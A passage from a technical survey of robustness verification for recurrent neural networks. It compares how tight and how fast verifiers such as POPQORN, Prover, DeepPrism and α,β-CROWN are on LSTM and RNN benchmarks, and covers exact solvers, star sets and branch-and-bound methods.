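With $\alpha=0.674$, however, the formula as printed penalizes tilt very heavily. Tilting a flat lower plane that sits at the product's minimum makes it rise across the rectangle by $|A|\Delta_x$ in one direction and $|B|\Delta_y$ in the other. If $R$ is the larger rise, the tilt can raise the centre by at most $R$, because the plane still can't exceed the product at the product's lowest point, but it adds $2R$ to the corner differences. Tilting can therefore improve the objective only if $\alpha R>2(1-\alpha)R$,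 or $\alpha>2/3$. At 0.674 the improvement is barely possible, and only when the plane rises by nearly the same amount in both directions. For the product in the table above, a flat plane at 0.14 scores better under the printed formula than plane A, which is twice as high at the centre.

The paper's introduction describes a different second term, the distance from the highest point of the upper plane to the lowest point of the lower one. With the same weight, this version penalises steepness much less, and plane A scores better than the flat plane. It also splits into separate problems for the two planes. Anyone reproducing DeepPrism would have to check which version the code uses.

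DeepPrism's reported gain over Prover is sometimes large when both use one plane per bound. On an LSTM that reads MNIST images in four frames, DeepPrism certified 83% of the tested images at $\varepsilon=0.012$, while Prover certified 45%. The difference mostly disappears when both verifiers mix several planes. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the gradient descent, which reaches similar results from different starting planes.

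SLiR's results on feed-forward networks follow the same pattern. On a six-layer tanh network, Kern and colleagues certified 16 of 100 images with SLiR's initial lines and 10 with α-CROWN's, skipping images that the network misclassified. After both verifiers optimised their slopes, SLiR certified 21 images and α-CROWN certified 20.

Adding more candidate planes can help more than improving each one. DeepPrism also tested dividing the rectangle into up to 16 smaller rectangles instead of four triangles. With two stacked LSTM layers and $\varepsilon=0.017$, this raised the certified share from 45% to 76% and roughly doubled the running time. With one layer, the share stayed at 38%, possibly because extra regions often produce planes the verifier already has, as in the one-cell example, where five linear programs found only two planes. Ryou and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their own tests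 and suggest that a network with more layers has more weights to adjust, which gives the descent more ways to find a mixture that proves the property.

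## How tight and how fast the bounds are, compared with feed-forward and convolutional networks

Nobody knows the true minimum adversarial perturbation for most recurrent networks, so researchers usually compare a certified radius with the smallest successful attack they can find. The minimum lies between the two. If the smallest attack found is 13 times the certified radius, the certified radius may be up to 13 times too small, but the search may also have missed much smaller attacks.

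### POPQORN's radii and the attacks

Ko and colleagues made this comparison on seven vanilla RNNs and five LSTMs that classify MNIST images of handwritten digits. They cut each image into 4, 7 or 14 frames of 7, 4 or 2 rows of pixels respectively, and let every frame change by up to $\varepsilon$.

The POPQORN paper's attack, C&W-Ada, adapts a standard one by Carlini and Wagner. It prioritizes changing the network's answer and, once it has succeeded, shrinking the change to the input. Its score is the largest change to any single frame, so it can be compared with POPQORN's radius per frame.

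They also computed an estimate called CLEVER-RNN. Let $g(X_0)$ be the margin on the original input, and let $L_t$ be the largest dual norm that the margin's gradient with respect to frame $t$ reaches within some radius $\varepsilon_0$. Changing every frame by $\varepsilon$ lowers the margin by at most $\varepsilon\sum_tL_t$, so the answer can't change below

$$\min\left\{\frac{g(X_0)}{\sum_tL_t},\ \varepsilon_0\right\}.$$

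The CLEVER-RNN score would be a certificate if it were computed from the true values of $L_t$. CLEVER-RNN only estimates these values from sampled gradients, which may not include the steepest ones, so the score does not guarantee robustness.

The table gives the averages in the $\ell_\infty$ norm for networks with 32 hidden units.

| Network | Certified radius | CLEVER-RNN | Attack | Attack ÷ certified |
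|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla RNN, 4 steps | 0.0190 | 0.0831 | 0.2561 | 13 |
| LSTM, 4 steps | 0.0202 | 0.0765 | 0.2546 | 13 |
| Vanilla RNN, 7 steps | 0.0131 | 0.0841 | 0.2424 | 19 |
| LSTM, 7 steps | 0.0165 | 0.0924 | 0.2635 | 16 |
| Vanilla RNN, 14 steps | 0.0083 | 0.0931 | 0.2891 | 35 |
| LSTM, 14 steps | 0.0099 | 0.1220 | 0.3148 | 32 |

At least on these networks, the gap grows with the number of time steps and hardly depends on whether the network has gates. The LSTM's gap is slightly smaller than the vanilla RNN's at every length, even though bounding an LSTM requires planes for three products per hidden unit at each step.

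Ko and colleagues write that all three measures generally fall as the number of steps grows, but in the $\ell_\infty$ norm only the certified radius does. In the $\ell_2$ norm, the attack on the vanilla RNN shrinks from 1.38 per frame at 4 steps to 0.76 at 14, but the frames are smaller too. Multiplying by $\sqrt T$ gives the size of the change to the whole image, which is nearly the same at 4 steps (2.75) and 14 steps (2.84). After the same conversion, the certified radius still falls from 0.41 at 4 steps to 0.18 at 14. The attack results therefore don't suggest that the networks with more steps are less robust, and looser bounds are the most likely reason for the smaller certificates.

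It is harder to establish how loose the bounds are, because the attack doesn't find the smallest adversarial perturbation. If CLEVER-RNN were accurate, the certified radius would be about 4 times too small at 4 steps and 11 or 12 times too small at 14. Evidence from one small feed-forward network suggests that the attack is the better measure. Boopathy and colleagues could compute that network's exact minimum, which averaged 0.083. Their attack needed 0.087, while the original CLEVER score was only 0.053. But an attack that works well on a two-layer network may do worse on a recurrent one. CLEVER-RNN can also overestimate the minimum. In the $\ell_1$ norm, its average score for the vanilla RNN with 14 steps and 64 units is 2.60, although the attack succeeds at 2.11.

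The experiment also doesn't show how the bounds change as a sequence gets longer, because adding steps only cuts the same image into thinner strips. Each frame has 196 pixels at 4 steps but only 56 at 14, so each step brings in less perturbed input. If the frames stayed the same size, the bounds might loosen faster as steps were added.

Wider networks got larger certificates, but this doesn't mean the bounds were tighter. Going from 32 to 128 units raised the certified radius of the 4-step vanilla RNN from 0.0190 to 0.0243. The attack distance rose proportionally more, from 0.256 to 0.354, so the ratio of attack distance to certified radius went up slightly.

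### The cost of the gates, and Prover's speed-up

The gates make LSTM bounds slow to compute. For an LSTM with 4 frames, POPQORN took four hours to bound 1,000 inputs on 16 Tesla K80 GPUs, or about 230 GPU-seconds per input. With 14 frames, it took a day, or nearly 1,400 GPU-seconds per input. Apart from the LSTM bounds, all of the paper's experiments took about 10 hours on a single Titan X GPU.

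Later verifiers improved on both tightness and speed. Lin and colleagues say that Cert-RNN gets better results than POPQORN, but not by how much. They left Cert-RNN out of their own tests, so their results don't show how it compares with Prover or DeepPrism.

Ryou and colleagues compared Prover with POPQORN on an LSTM with 32 units that reads MNIST images in 7 frames and classifies 96.5% of them correctly. POPQORN was so slow that they used only ten correctly classified images. They perturbed one frame at a time and searched for the largest $\ell_\infty$ radius each method could certify. Prover certified a larger radius than POPQORN for every frame, even with a single plane per bound, and combining several planes increased the radius further.

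For a change to the first frame, which has to pass through all seven steps, the average times per image were:

| Verifier | Seconds per image |
|---|---|
| Prover, one plane per bound | 65 |
| Prover, mixed planes | 348 |
| POPQORN | 2,160 |

Ryou and colleagues' time for POPQORN is hard to reconcile with Ko and colleagues' figures. Ryou and colleagues used a Tesla V100, a newer and faster GPU than the K80, but still needed more time for 7 frames than Ko and colleagues' total implies for 14. Ko and colleagues may have processed many inputs at once on each GPU, which would reduce the time per input. If so, the 33-fold speed-up of Prover's faster version is partly due to differences in how the two groups ran POPQORN.

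### Certified shares on handwritten digits

One can also fix $\varepsilon$ and count the inputs that a verifier certifies, instead of searching for the largest radius. Ryou and colleagues did this with $\varepsilon=0.010$ on the first 100 correctly classified MNIST images, letting all frames change at once. Lin and colleagues used $\varepsilon=0.012$ and drew 100 test images at random, skipping any that the network misclassified. Both tested LSTMs with the same numbers of frames, units and stacked layers.

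| Frames | Stacked layers × units | Prover, one plane, 0.010 | Prover, mixed planes, 0.010 | Prover, one plane, 0.012 | DeepPrism, one plane, 0.012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 × 32 | 89% | 91% | 45% | 83% |
| 4 | 2 × 32 | 73% | 92% | 49% | 68% |
| 4 | 3 × 32 | 65% | 95% | 25% | 59% |
| 4 | 1 × 64 | 92% | 93% | 81% | 88% |
| 4 | 1 × 128 | 95% | 95% | 86% | 93% |
| 7 | 1 × 32 | 56% | 63% | 14% | 53% |

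Sequence length again reduces the certification rate the most. Going from 4 frames to 7 lowers Prover's rate by about 30 percentage points at $\varepsilon=0.010$, whether or not it mixes planes. Stacking layers also lowers the rate when each bound has one plane, but mixing planes fully recovers that loss.

DeepPrism leads Prover by 38 points at 4 frames and 39 at 7 when the network has a single layer of 32 units, but by only 7 points with 64 or 128 units. Lin and colleagues also ran RNN-Guard, a 2023 verifier that uses a variant of zonotopes. It certified fewer images than Prover on all six networks and took about four times as long.

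Lin and colleagues write that the remaining difference between the verifiers is not significant when both mix several planes, although a figure caption describes a gap in DeepPrism's favour that widens with the perturbation. Their tables suggest why the choice of the first plane matters less with stacked layers. On the three-layer network, DeepPrism with planes from four triangles certified 92% of the images at $\varepsilon=0.011$ and 49% at 0.014. Interpolating gives about 78% at 0.012, far above the 59% it certified with one plane. On the one-layer network with 4 frames, the same interpolation gives 82%, no better than the 83% from a single plane.

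Certification at one fixed radius is now fairly quick. With one plane per bound, Lin and colleagues needed about 1.5 seconds per image for Prover and 1.8 for DeepPrism on the smallest network, using an RTX 4090, a recent consumer GPU. With mixed planes on a V100, Ryou and colleagues needed 14.5 seconds for the same network, 27 seconds for one with 64 units and 52 seconds for one with 128. Doubling the number of units roughly doubled the time, although the matrix arithmetic should grow with the cube of that number. At these sizes, most of the time probably goes into work that grows with the number of planes.

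### Speech, motion sensors and film reviews

Ryou and colleagues' speech classifiers have two stacked LSTM layers behind a small ReLU layer. The spoken-digit classifier has 32 units per LSTM layer, processes 14.7 frames on average and is 83.6% accurate. At a perturbation level of −70 dB, mixing bounding planes roughly doubled the number of recordings that Prover certified.

Speech commands are harder to certify because the dataset has 35 words, so the verifier has to bound the margin over 34 rivals instead of 9. For a classifier with 50 units per layer and 80% accuracy, Prover with mixed planes certified 75% of the correctly classified recordings at −110 dB and 46% at −100 dB. This means that only about 37% of all recordings were both correctly classified and certified at −100 dB.

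These perturbations are also tiny. At −100 dB, each sample may change by up to a hundred-thousandth of the loudest amplitude. A 16-bit recording stores amplitudes in whole steps, with at most 32,768 between silence and the loudest possible sound. The permitted change is therefore at most a third of a step, so the certified region around such a recording contains no other 16-bit recording. At −80 dB, an attacker could change a sample by up to three steps.

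DeepPrism's large gain on images does not carry over to speech. With one plane per bound, the results were:

| Data and perturbation | Prover | DeepPrism |
|---|---|---|
| Speech commands, −100 dB | 44% | 46% |
| Speech commands, −90 dB | 14% | 14% |
| Spoken digits, −90 dB | 86% | 88% |
| Spoken digits, −80 dB | 70% | 72% |
| Film reviews, $\varepsilon=0.05$ | 77% | 84% |
| Film reviews, $\varepsilon=0.07$ | 48% | 59% |
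| Film reviews, $\varepsilon=0.09$ | 27% | 28% |

One possible reason is that the verifier also has to bound the squares and logarithms that turn sound into frames, and better planes for the gates don't remove the slack there. More planes do help. On speech commands at −100 dB, dividing each rectangle into 16 raised DeepPrism's share to 67%, but the time per recording rose from 15 seconds to 458.

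The film-review classifier sorts text by sentiment, and $\varepsilon$ limits the change to each coordinate of a word's embedding. Lin and colleagues justify this measure by arguing that words with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. But the certified region around a word may contain no other word, as with POPQORN's radii for questions.

The largest network in these papers classifies movements such as walking from a phone's motion sensors. It has four stacked layers with 256 units each, reads up to six seconds of data in half-second windows and reaches 88% accuracy. At every radius, Prover certified more of the 100 tested inputs with mixed planes than with single planes. Prover also ran faster than on speech, because with six activities it had only five incorrect ones to rule out for each input.

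### Beside feed-forward and convolutional networks

Boopathy and colleagues published the same kind of comparison between certificates and attacks for CNN-Cert. On ReLU networks, their results also show how tight CROWN's certificates are, because the two methods give identical certificates when they use the same linear bounds on the activations. CNN-Cert ran 2.5 to 11.4 times faster than CROWN. For other activations, its linear bounds are more accurate, and its certified radius was up to 260% larger.

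The next table divides the attack distance by the certified radius for some of their MNIST networks and some of Ko and colleagues'.

| Network | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 2 layers, 20 neurons each | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Convolutional, 4 layers, 5 filters | 3.0 | 18 | 43 |
| Convolutional with max-pooling (LeNet) | 14 | 78 | 120 |
| Vanilla RNN, 4 steps, 32 units | 13 | 6.8 | 4.9 |
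| LSTM, 4 steps, 32 units | 13 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| Vanilla RNN, 14 steps, 64 units | 38 | 18 | 13 |

In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the bounds for a recurrent network with 4 steps look about four times as loose as those for a convolutional network with 4 layers. In the other two norms, the convolutional network's bounds look looser. CLEVER scores show the same reversal, so a weak attack alone is unlikely to explain it. Whether recurrent networks are harder to certify tightly therefore seems to depend on the norm.

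Besides recurrence, max-pooling and network size also loosen bounds. LeNet's gap in the $\ell_\infty$ norm is 14 with max-pooling and 4.5 without it. The version with pooling resists attacks better, but its certified radius is less than half as large. Like a gate product, max-pooling needs a linear bound that covers several variables at once. On a larger, seven-layer network for Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs, the attack distance was 0.48, well over 1,000 times the certified radius of 0.0003.

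The comparison is rough for other reasons too. Boopathy and colleagues averaged over 10 images, each with a randomly chosen rival class. The two groups used different attacks and trained their networks separately, some with different activation functions. The convolutional network with 5 filters is also much larger, with 8,680 hidden neurons, while an LSTM with 32 units and 4 frames computes 128 hidden values from 384 gate products.

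CNN-Cert took only 2.3 seconds per image on a CPU for that convolutional network, despite its size. It took 17 seconds for one with 34,720 neurons and 192 seconds for a seven-layer network with pooling. POPQORN took 230 seconds on a GPU for the small LSTM, which is much more time per neuron, probably because it runs a gradient search for each plane. Prover narrows the gap considerably, but its fastest published times are for testing one radius, whereas CNN-Cert's are for finding the largest radius it can certify.

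### How far to trust the benchmarks

The most reliable of these results compare two verifiers on the same trained network and the same inputs. A lead of 83% to 45% on 100 images is too large to be explained by sampling error. A lead of 46% to 44% on 100 recordings is a difference of only two recordings, and the standard error of each percentage is about 5 points. Averages can vary less. When Boopathy and colleagues repeated two of their tests with 100 images instead of 10, the average certified radii changed by less than 4%.

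Comparing results from different papers can be badly misleading. POPQORN's radii for the LSTM with 4 frames and 32 units average 0.0202, with a standard deviation of 0.0055. By the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, at least 69% of them exceed 0.012, whatever their distribution. Lin and colleagues report only 45% at that radius for Prover on a network of the same size. At 7 frames, the figures are at least 51% for POPQORN and 14% for Prover. But when Ryou and colleagues ran both verifiers on the same network, Prover gave the tighter bounds. The networks in the two papers may have differed in robustness, since training can affect a certified radius as much as the verifier does. Another possible reason is that Ko and colleagues' POPQORN radii hold against one chosen rival class instead of all nine.

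Some of the published numbers also look wrong. In Lin and colleagues' tables, RNN-Guard's shares on film reviews (51, 39, 27, 11 and 0) are identical, in the same order, to its shares on spoken digits. DeepPrism's running times with 16 rectangles on a two-layer network match its times with 4 rectangles on a different network to the hundredth of a second at all six radii. Both are probably copying errors, and the second leaves the running time with 16 rectangles on the two-layer network uncertain.

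In all of these comparisons, the testers had built the tool that performed best. They know how to configure their own verifier and may run a rival's less efficiently. A fairer test would have an independent group run POPQORN, Cert-RNN, Prover and DeepPrism on the same weights and attack every input that remains uncertified. Without such attacks, we can't tell from a certified share of 53% how many of the other inputs are vulnerable. Apart from the motion-sensor classifier, the LSTMs in these tests have at most 128 units per layer, and most read fewer than 20 frames, so the results are weak evidence about larger models or sequences of hundreds of steps.

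## Exact solvers and general-purpose verifiers on the unrolled network

Ko and colleagues argued that feed-forward methods don't directly apply to recurrent networks, because the input arrives in pieces and gated cells multiply variables together. Both were real obstacles for the verification software of 2018. But a recurrent network run for a fixed number of time steps is a finite list of operations on earlier results, called a computation graph, so a verifier that accepts any such graph needs no separate method for recurrence.

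### Mixed-integer programs for ReLU networks

A mixed-integer program minimises a linear function under linear constraints, with the extra condition that some variables must be whole numbers. ReLU networks fit this format because the graph of a ReLU consists of two straight pieces. Take a neuron with output $a$ and pre-activation $y$ in a proven range $[l,u]$, where $l<0<u$. Let $z$ be 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it isn't. Four inequalities then describe the neuron exactly:

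$$a\ge0,\qquad a\ge y,\qquad a\le uz,\qquad a\le y-l(1-z),\qquad z\in\{0,1\}.$$

If $z=1$, the second and fourth constraints force $a=y$. If $z=0$, the first and third force $a=0$. The affine maps become equations, and for the $\ell_\infty$ norm the limits on each frame become inequalities. The solver then minimizes the margin over a rival class. A positive minimum proves that no allowed input gives the rival a higher score, and an input that attains a negative minimum is an adversarial example. Given enough time, the solver always reaches one of these results, so the method is complete as well as sound.

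Akintunde and colleagues applied this encoding to recurrent networks in 2019. According to *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023), their networks were policies that choose an agent's next action and store a memory of earlier observations. Their tool, RNSVerify, unrolls the ReLU network in one of two ways and passes the result to a mixed-integer solver. "Input on Start" feeds every frame into the first layer and carries each one forward to its time step, while "Input on Demand" feeds each frame in at its own time step. With 14 frames, Input on Start makes 91 copies of frames, but copying requires only equations and no extra integer variables.

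The number of whole-number variables matters more. A network with $s$ hidden units and $T$ time steps has up to $sT$ of them, one for each ReLU whose input can take either sign, so 32 units and 14 steps give up to 448. Sharing weights between time steps doesn't reduce this number, because the same unit may be active at one step and inactive at the next. A solver discards large groups of combinations without trying them, but the number it must try in the worst case still doubles with every added variable. *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks* (2017), which solved the corresponding problem for networks with three layers, lists the number of variables, "especially binary variables", among the main influences on running time. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, avoid this growth by not unrolling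 the network.

The small ReLU network that showed how bounds loosen over time also shows what the whole-number variables contribute. Its units were

$$p^{(t)}=\max\!\left(p^{(t-1)}-q^{(t-1)}+x^{(t)},\,0\right),\qquad q^{(t)}=x^{(t)}+1,$$

with every $x^{(t)}$ in $[-1,1]$. The largest pre-activation of $p$ at step 3 is 1, but back-substitution with CROWN's lines could only prove 1.33. If the solver lets $z$ take any value between 0 and 1, the four inequalities allow everything up to CROWN's chord, and the bound is again 1.33. Fixing $z$ at step 2 removes the whole excess. If $p$ was inactive at step 2, its pre-activation at step 3 is $x^{(3)}-x^{(2)}-1$, which is at most 1. If $p$ was active, $x^{(2)}$ cancels and leaves $p^{(1)}-q^{(1)}+x^{(3)}-1$, which is at most 0. The larger of the two is the true maximum.

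This encoding can't represent sigmoid or tanh exactly because no finite number of straight pieces reproduces a curve. A solver could enclose the curve between piecewise linear functions, but its answer would then be a bound instead of the exact minimum. The program would also grow quickly, since approximating tanh to within 0.01 on $[-3,3]$ takes about 19 pieces of equal width, and an LSTM applies five sigmoid or tanh functions per hidden unit at every time step. The gate products aren't piecewise linear either, so the solver would have to enclose them too, for instance between McCormick planes. The encoding therefore allows exact solving for vanilla networks with ReLU, but not for LSTMs, GRUs or vanilla networks with tanh.

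### Star sets

A star set describes all the values that a layer can take and moves forward through the network. It has a centre $c$, basis vectors $v_1,\dots,v_m$ and a condition $P$ on their coefficients:

$$\Theta=\Bigl\{c+\sum_{i=1}^m\alpha_iv_i\ :\ P(\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_m)\text{ holds}\Bigr\}.$$

If $P$ only requires each $\alpha_i$ to lie between −1 and 1, the star is a zonotope, as in Cert-RNN. Further linear inequalities in $P$ can remove parts of that zonotope. An affine map changes the centre and the basis vectors but not $P$, and cutting the set along a plane only adds an inequality to $P$. *NNV* (2020), which describes a toolbox built on star sets, cites the ease of these two operations as the advantage of star sets over ordinary polyhedra.

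At a ReLU whose input can take either sign, the exact algorithm splits the star in two and sets the neuron to zero in the negative part. The output is a union of stars, and their number can double at each such ReLU, just as the number of cases can in the mixed-integer encoding. The approximate algorithm keeps a single star, adds a coefficient for the ReLU's output, and constrains that coefficient to the triangle formed by the chord and the two lower lines. This keeps both lower lines, while back-substitution must choose one. However, finding a neuron's exact range within the star requires linear programming.

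Tran and colleagues extended star-set verification to recurrent networks in 2023. The verification tool NNV now offers both exact and approximate analysis for these networks, according to its developers in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025). When a property fails, the exact analysis can construct the complete set of inputs that violate it, rather than just the single adversarial example an attack finds.

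*Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers* (2023) extends NNV to LSTMs that classify sound, and represents a whole sequence, with its feature values at every time step, as one star. The exact algorithm again needs piecewise-linear activations. A sigmoid isn't linear on any interval, so splitting the star a finite number of times can't give the exact output set of an LSTM.

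### Searching over changes to a video

A search over a grid can provide guarantees for any type of recurrent cell. Wu and Kwiatkowska used one in *Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos* (2020) for video classifiers in which a convolutional network extracts features from each frame and a recurrent network tracks how those features change. The attacker alters the optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the picture moves between neighbouring frames.

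Suppose the margin changes by at most $K$ for each unit of change in the flow. If every permitted flow lies within distance $r$ of a grid point, and the margin exceeds $Kr$ at every grid point, then the margin is positive for every permitted flow. This reduces certification to a finite search, but a grid with ten values for each of 20 coordinates already has $10^{20}$ points. To avoid checking them all, Wu and Kwiatkowska use a gradient-based search to lower an upper bound on the minimum adversarial perturbation, and A*, a standard path-finding algorithm, to raise a lower bound. The gap between the bounds narrows as the search runs, and the user can stop it at any time. The guarantee requires a valid $K$, and it covers changes to the flow, not arbitrary changes to the pixels.

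### Bounding a graph one operation at a time

POPQORN uses bounds derived by hand for each type of cell. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) automates such derivations. It compares earlier practice to the time before automatic differentiation, when researchers had to program the gradients of every new network. The accompanying library, auto_LiRPA, takes an ordinary PyTorch model, reads its computation graph and computes linear bounds on the output.

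The library needs one rule for each type of operation. A rule takes the coefficients on an operation's result and returns coefficients on its inputs, plus a constant. For affine maps, activation functions and multiplications, the rules are the usual steps of back-substitution. Division and matrix products of two varying quantities have rules of the same form.

The order of the steps matters because several later operations may use the same result, such as an LSTM's cell state. For each node of the graph, auto_LiRPA counts the unprocessed later operations that use its result and replaces the node only when the count reaches zero. By then it has added up the coefficients from every route, as POPQORN's hand-derived sum $u=e+v\odot\beta^{oc}$ does for the cell state.

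The activation functions and products still need input ranges, and computing these takes most of the time. Let $r$ be the time for one ordinary run of the network. Xu and colleagues give three main options, shown here for an LSTM with 32 units and ten output classes that reads a 784-pixel image in 14 frames.

| How the verifier finds the ranges | Total time | For this LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Back-substitution from every neuron | $r$ × number of neurons that need a range | about 2,240 runs |
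| Linear bounds passed forward | $r$ × number of perturbed inputs | about 784 runs |
| Intervals passed forward, then one back-substitution | $r$ × number of outputs | about 10 runs |

These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and a GPU can do much of the work in parallel. The methods that need less computation also give looser bounds. Xu and colleagues work through the same small network as Marzari and colleagues. Passing linear bounds forward through this network gives the same upper bound as back-substitution, but the lower bound is no better than the one from intervals.

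Their experiment on text shows that a verifier can process an LSTM without certifying anything useful about it. They trained two sentiment classifiers on sentences from SST-2, a dataset of film reviews. One was a bidirectional LSTM with 64 units, and the other was a one-layer Transformer, a network that relates all the words of a sentence to each other at once. Neither was trained specifically for robustness. The attacker could replace words with synonyms. The percentages below are the share of all test sentences that the network classifies correctly and the verifier certifies.

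| | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without any change | 84.9% | 82.0% |
| Certified for one replaced word, intervals | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Certified for one replaced word, linear bounds passed forward | 0% | 60.6% |
| Certified for one replaced word, forward bounds and a final back-substitution | 0% | 65.0% |

Xu and colleagues don't report attacks on these classifiers, so some of the uncertified sentences may be vulnerable. But a single synonym is unlikely to change nearly all of the LSTM's answers, so loose bounds are the more likely explanation. The LSTM processes a 32-word sentence in 32 time steps in each direction, with three products per unit at each step, whereas the Transformer has one layer for a sentence of any length. The test also left out the most computationally demanding option, back-substitution from every neuron, which POPQORN uses. The network matters as much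 as the verifier, since an LSTM of the same design reached about 77% after training for certifiability.

### Splitting the range of a gate's input

When the first bounds fail, a verifier can split the problem into cases and bound each one separately. This method, called branch and bound, produced the exact answer for the two-unit network above. Lin and Hong split hidden units of vanilla networks in a similar way. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extended branch and bound to any operation in the graph, including the gate products of an LSTM. Its method, GenBaB, is part of α,β-CROWN, a verifier that grew out of CROWN and uses auto_LiRPA for its bounds.

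GenBaB first optimises the bounds without splitting anything. It treats an LSTM's sigmoids, tanhs and multiplications as separate operations. For each multiplication, it takes a weighted average of the two lower McCormick planes and another of the two upper planes, and adjusts the weights by gradient steps that tighten the bound on the final output. Prover also mixes valid planes, but fits each plane to the combined function $\sigma(x)\cdot\tanh(y)$.

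If the proof still fails, GenBaB picks a neuron and splits its range $[l,u]$ at a point $p$, which gives one problem for $[l,p]$ and one for $[p,u]$. It discards every problem whose bound is positive and splits the others again. The proof succeeds when no problems are left and fails if time runs out first.

In the earlier example, with the forget gate in $[0.6,0.8]$ and the old cell state in $[0.8,1.2]$, a single McCormick plane lies up to 0.08 below the product. Cutting the cell state's range at 1.0 reduces this maximum gap to 0.04 on each side. Because the same cell state also feeds a tanh, the cut tightens the bounds on both operations. More cuts shrink the gap but never close it, whereas a ReLU becomes exactly linear after one cut at zero. Each additional neuron that is cut can double the number of subproblems, and an LSTM with 32 units and 7 frames has 672 products.

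GenBaB therefore needs good cutting points. Zero is the only sensible choice for a ReLU, but for other functions the middle of the range is often a poor one. Shi and colleagues compute cutting points in advance for many possible ranges, choosing the $p$ that minimizes the area, or volume for a product, between the upper and lower bounds on the two sides of the cut. If a neuron feeds several operations, they add up the areas or volumes for those operations. They store the results in a table, which takes about 13 minutes to compute for an LSTM and can be reused for any number of inputs.

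GenBaB chooses the neuron by estimating how much each possible cut would improve the final bound. Recomputing the full bound for every candidate would take too long, so GenBaB updates only the operations that directly use the neuron, then inserts the linear bounds it saved for that neuron during the first run. These bounds express the neuron in terms of the network's input, so the estimate can skip the layers between the input and the neuron.

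Shi and colleagues tested three LSTMs. The first was the 7-frame MNIST network on which Prover had certified 63% of the images at $\varepsilon=0.01$. They trained the other two on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, using adversarial training, which fits the network to attacked images. These two networks take each image as four patches. The table gives counts out of 100 inputs.

| LSTM | $\varepsilon$ | Prover | α,β-CROWN without splitting | GenBaB | No attack found |
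|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 7 frames, 32 units | 0.01 | 63 | 82 | 84 | 98 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 frames, 32 units | 1/255 | 8 | 16 | 20 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 frames, 64 units | 1/255 | 3 | 9 | 14 | 100 |

On the MNIST network, an attack succeeds on two images and GenBaB certifies 84, which leaves 14 undecided. Prover leaves 35 undecided. For CIFAR-10, Shi and colleagues removed every image that plain CROWN could certify and every image whose classification their attack could change, so the low counts measure how the verifiers perform on hard cases rather than the proportion of ordinary images they can certify.

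The MNIST result is the strongest evidence against the claim that feed-forward methods don't transfer, because α,β-CROWN, a general verifier, beat Prover, which was designed for recurrent networks, on a network chosen by Prover's designers. α,β-CROWN's developers ran this comparison too, but their figure for Prover matches the one Ryou and colleagues published, so they don't seem to have run it badly. α,β-CROWN's advantage is more likely to come from optimising the ranges inside the network together with the final bound, which Prover doesn't do, than from better planes for each product. It bounds the sigmoid, the tanh and the multiplication separately, which usually gives a looser enclosure than bounding the combined function.

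Splitting itself added only 2, 4 and 5 verified inputs on the LSTMs. On feed-forward CIFAR-10 networks with four layers of 100 neurons, it raised the number verified from 28 to 58 with sigmoid activations and from 25 to 49 with tanh. On a small vision Transformer, it raised the number from 1 to 49, but splitting only the ReLUs gave 47. Splitting therefore seems to help less with products than with activation functions, at least within Shi and colleagues' limit of 300 seconds per input. One reason may be that GenBaB saves time by not recomputing the ranges of later neurons after a split, whereas Lin and Hong's splits tightened those ranges too.

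### Recurrent networks are missing from the main competition

VNN-COMP is an annual competition and the main public comparison of neural network verifiers. Teams submit their tools, and the organisers run them on cloud machines of equal cost. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues ranked seven tools on 25 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN came first, as it had in 2023 and 2024, followed by NeuralSAT and PyRAT, with NNV in fifth place. The networks ranged from an aircraft collision avoidance model with 13,000 parameters to an image classifier with 138 million. The benchmarks also included vision Transformers, object detection and models of power grids.

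None of the benchmarks contained a recurrent network, although α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and NNV all list recurrent networks among the types they support. Every proposed benchmark received enough votes to count, so nobody can have proposed a recurrent one. Even the benchmarks that involve sequences use networks without recurrence. One from Collins Aerospace uses convolutional networks to predict the remaining life of aircraft parts from sensor readings over time. In the safeNLP benchmark, a language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier handles only the two-layer ReLU network that classifies the list.

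This leaves the recurrent parts of these tools without an important public check. VNN-COMP gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. Two of its 2025 benchmarks, SAT ReLU and SoundnessBench, contain problems with answers the organisers already know, so they can detect when a verifier certifies a false claim. Both benchmarks use feed-forward ReLU networks, so they could miss a mistake in the rule for an LSTM's products. The missing term in Cert-RNN's printed formula shows that such mistakes happen.

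Research on recurrent networks has continued outside the competition, partly in control engineering. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) uses hybrid zonotopes, in which some error terms can only be −1 or 1. These terms can encode whether a ReLU is active, as integer variables do in a mixed-integer program.

A recurrent benchmark would fit VNN-COMP's existing rules, which allow six hours for each benchmark, or 216 seconds for each of 100 images. The 7-frame MNIST network already has published results from Prover and GenBaB for comparison. Longer sequences would be a harder test. Seven frames is the longest sequence in Shi and colleagues' LSTM experiments, and on sentences of up to 32 words, auto_LiRPA's linear bounds certified nothing for an LSTM without special training.

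## Guarantees obtained without unrolling

Jacoby and colleagues point out that real applications can run a recurrent network for hundreds of time steps, and an unrolled network grows with each step. Two kinds of proof can avoid this growth. An inductive proof shows that if a bound on the network's memory holds at any time step, it also holds at the next. A Lipschitz bound limits how much the output can change for a given change to the input, and for some networks a single bound holds for every sequence length.

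### Replacing the memory with a bounded input

Jacoby and colleagues' tool, RnnVerify, needs only one copy of the network. It cuts the connection between time steps and turns each memory unit, which stores a hidden value from the previous step, into an ordinary input. It also adds an input $t$ for the time, so the resulting feed-forward network has one more neuron than the original. A formula called an invariant limits the values that the former memory units may take at time $t$.

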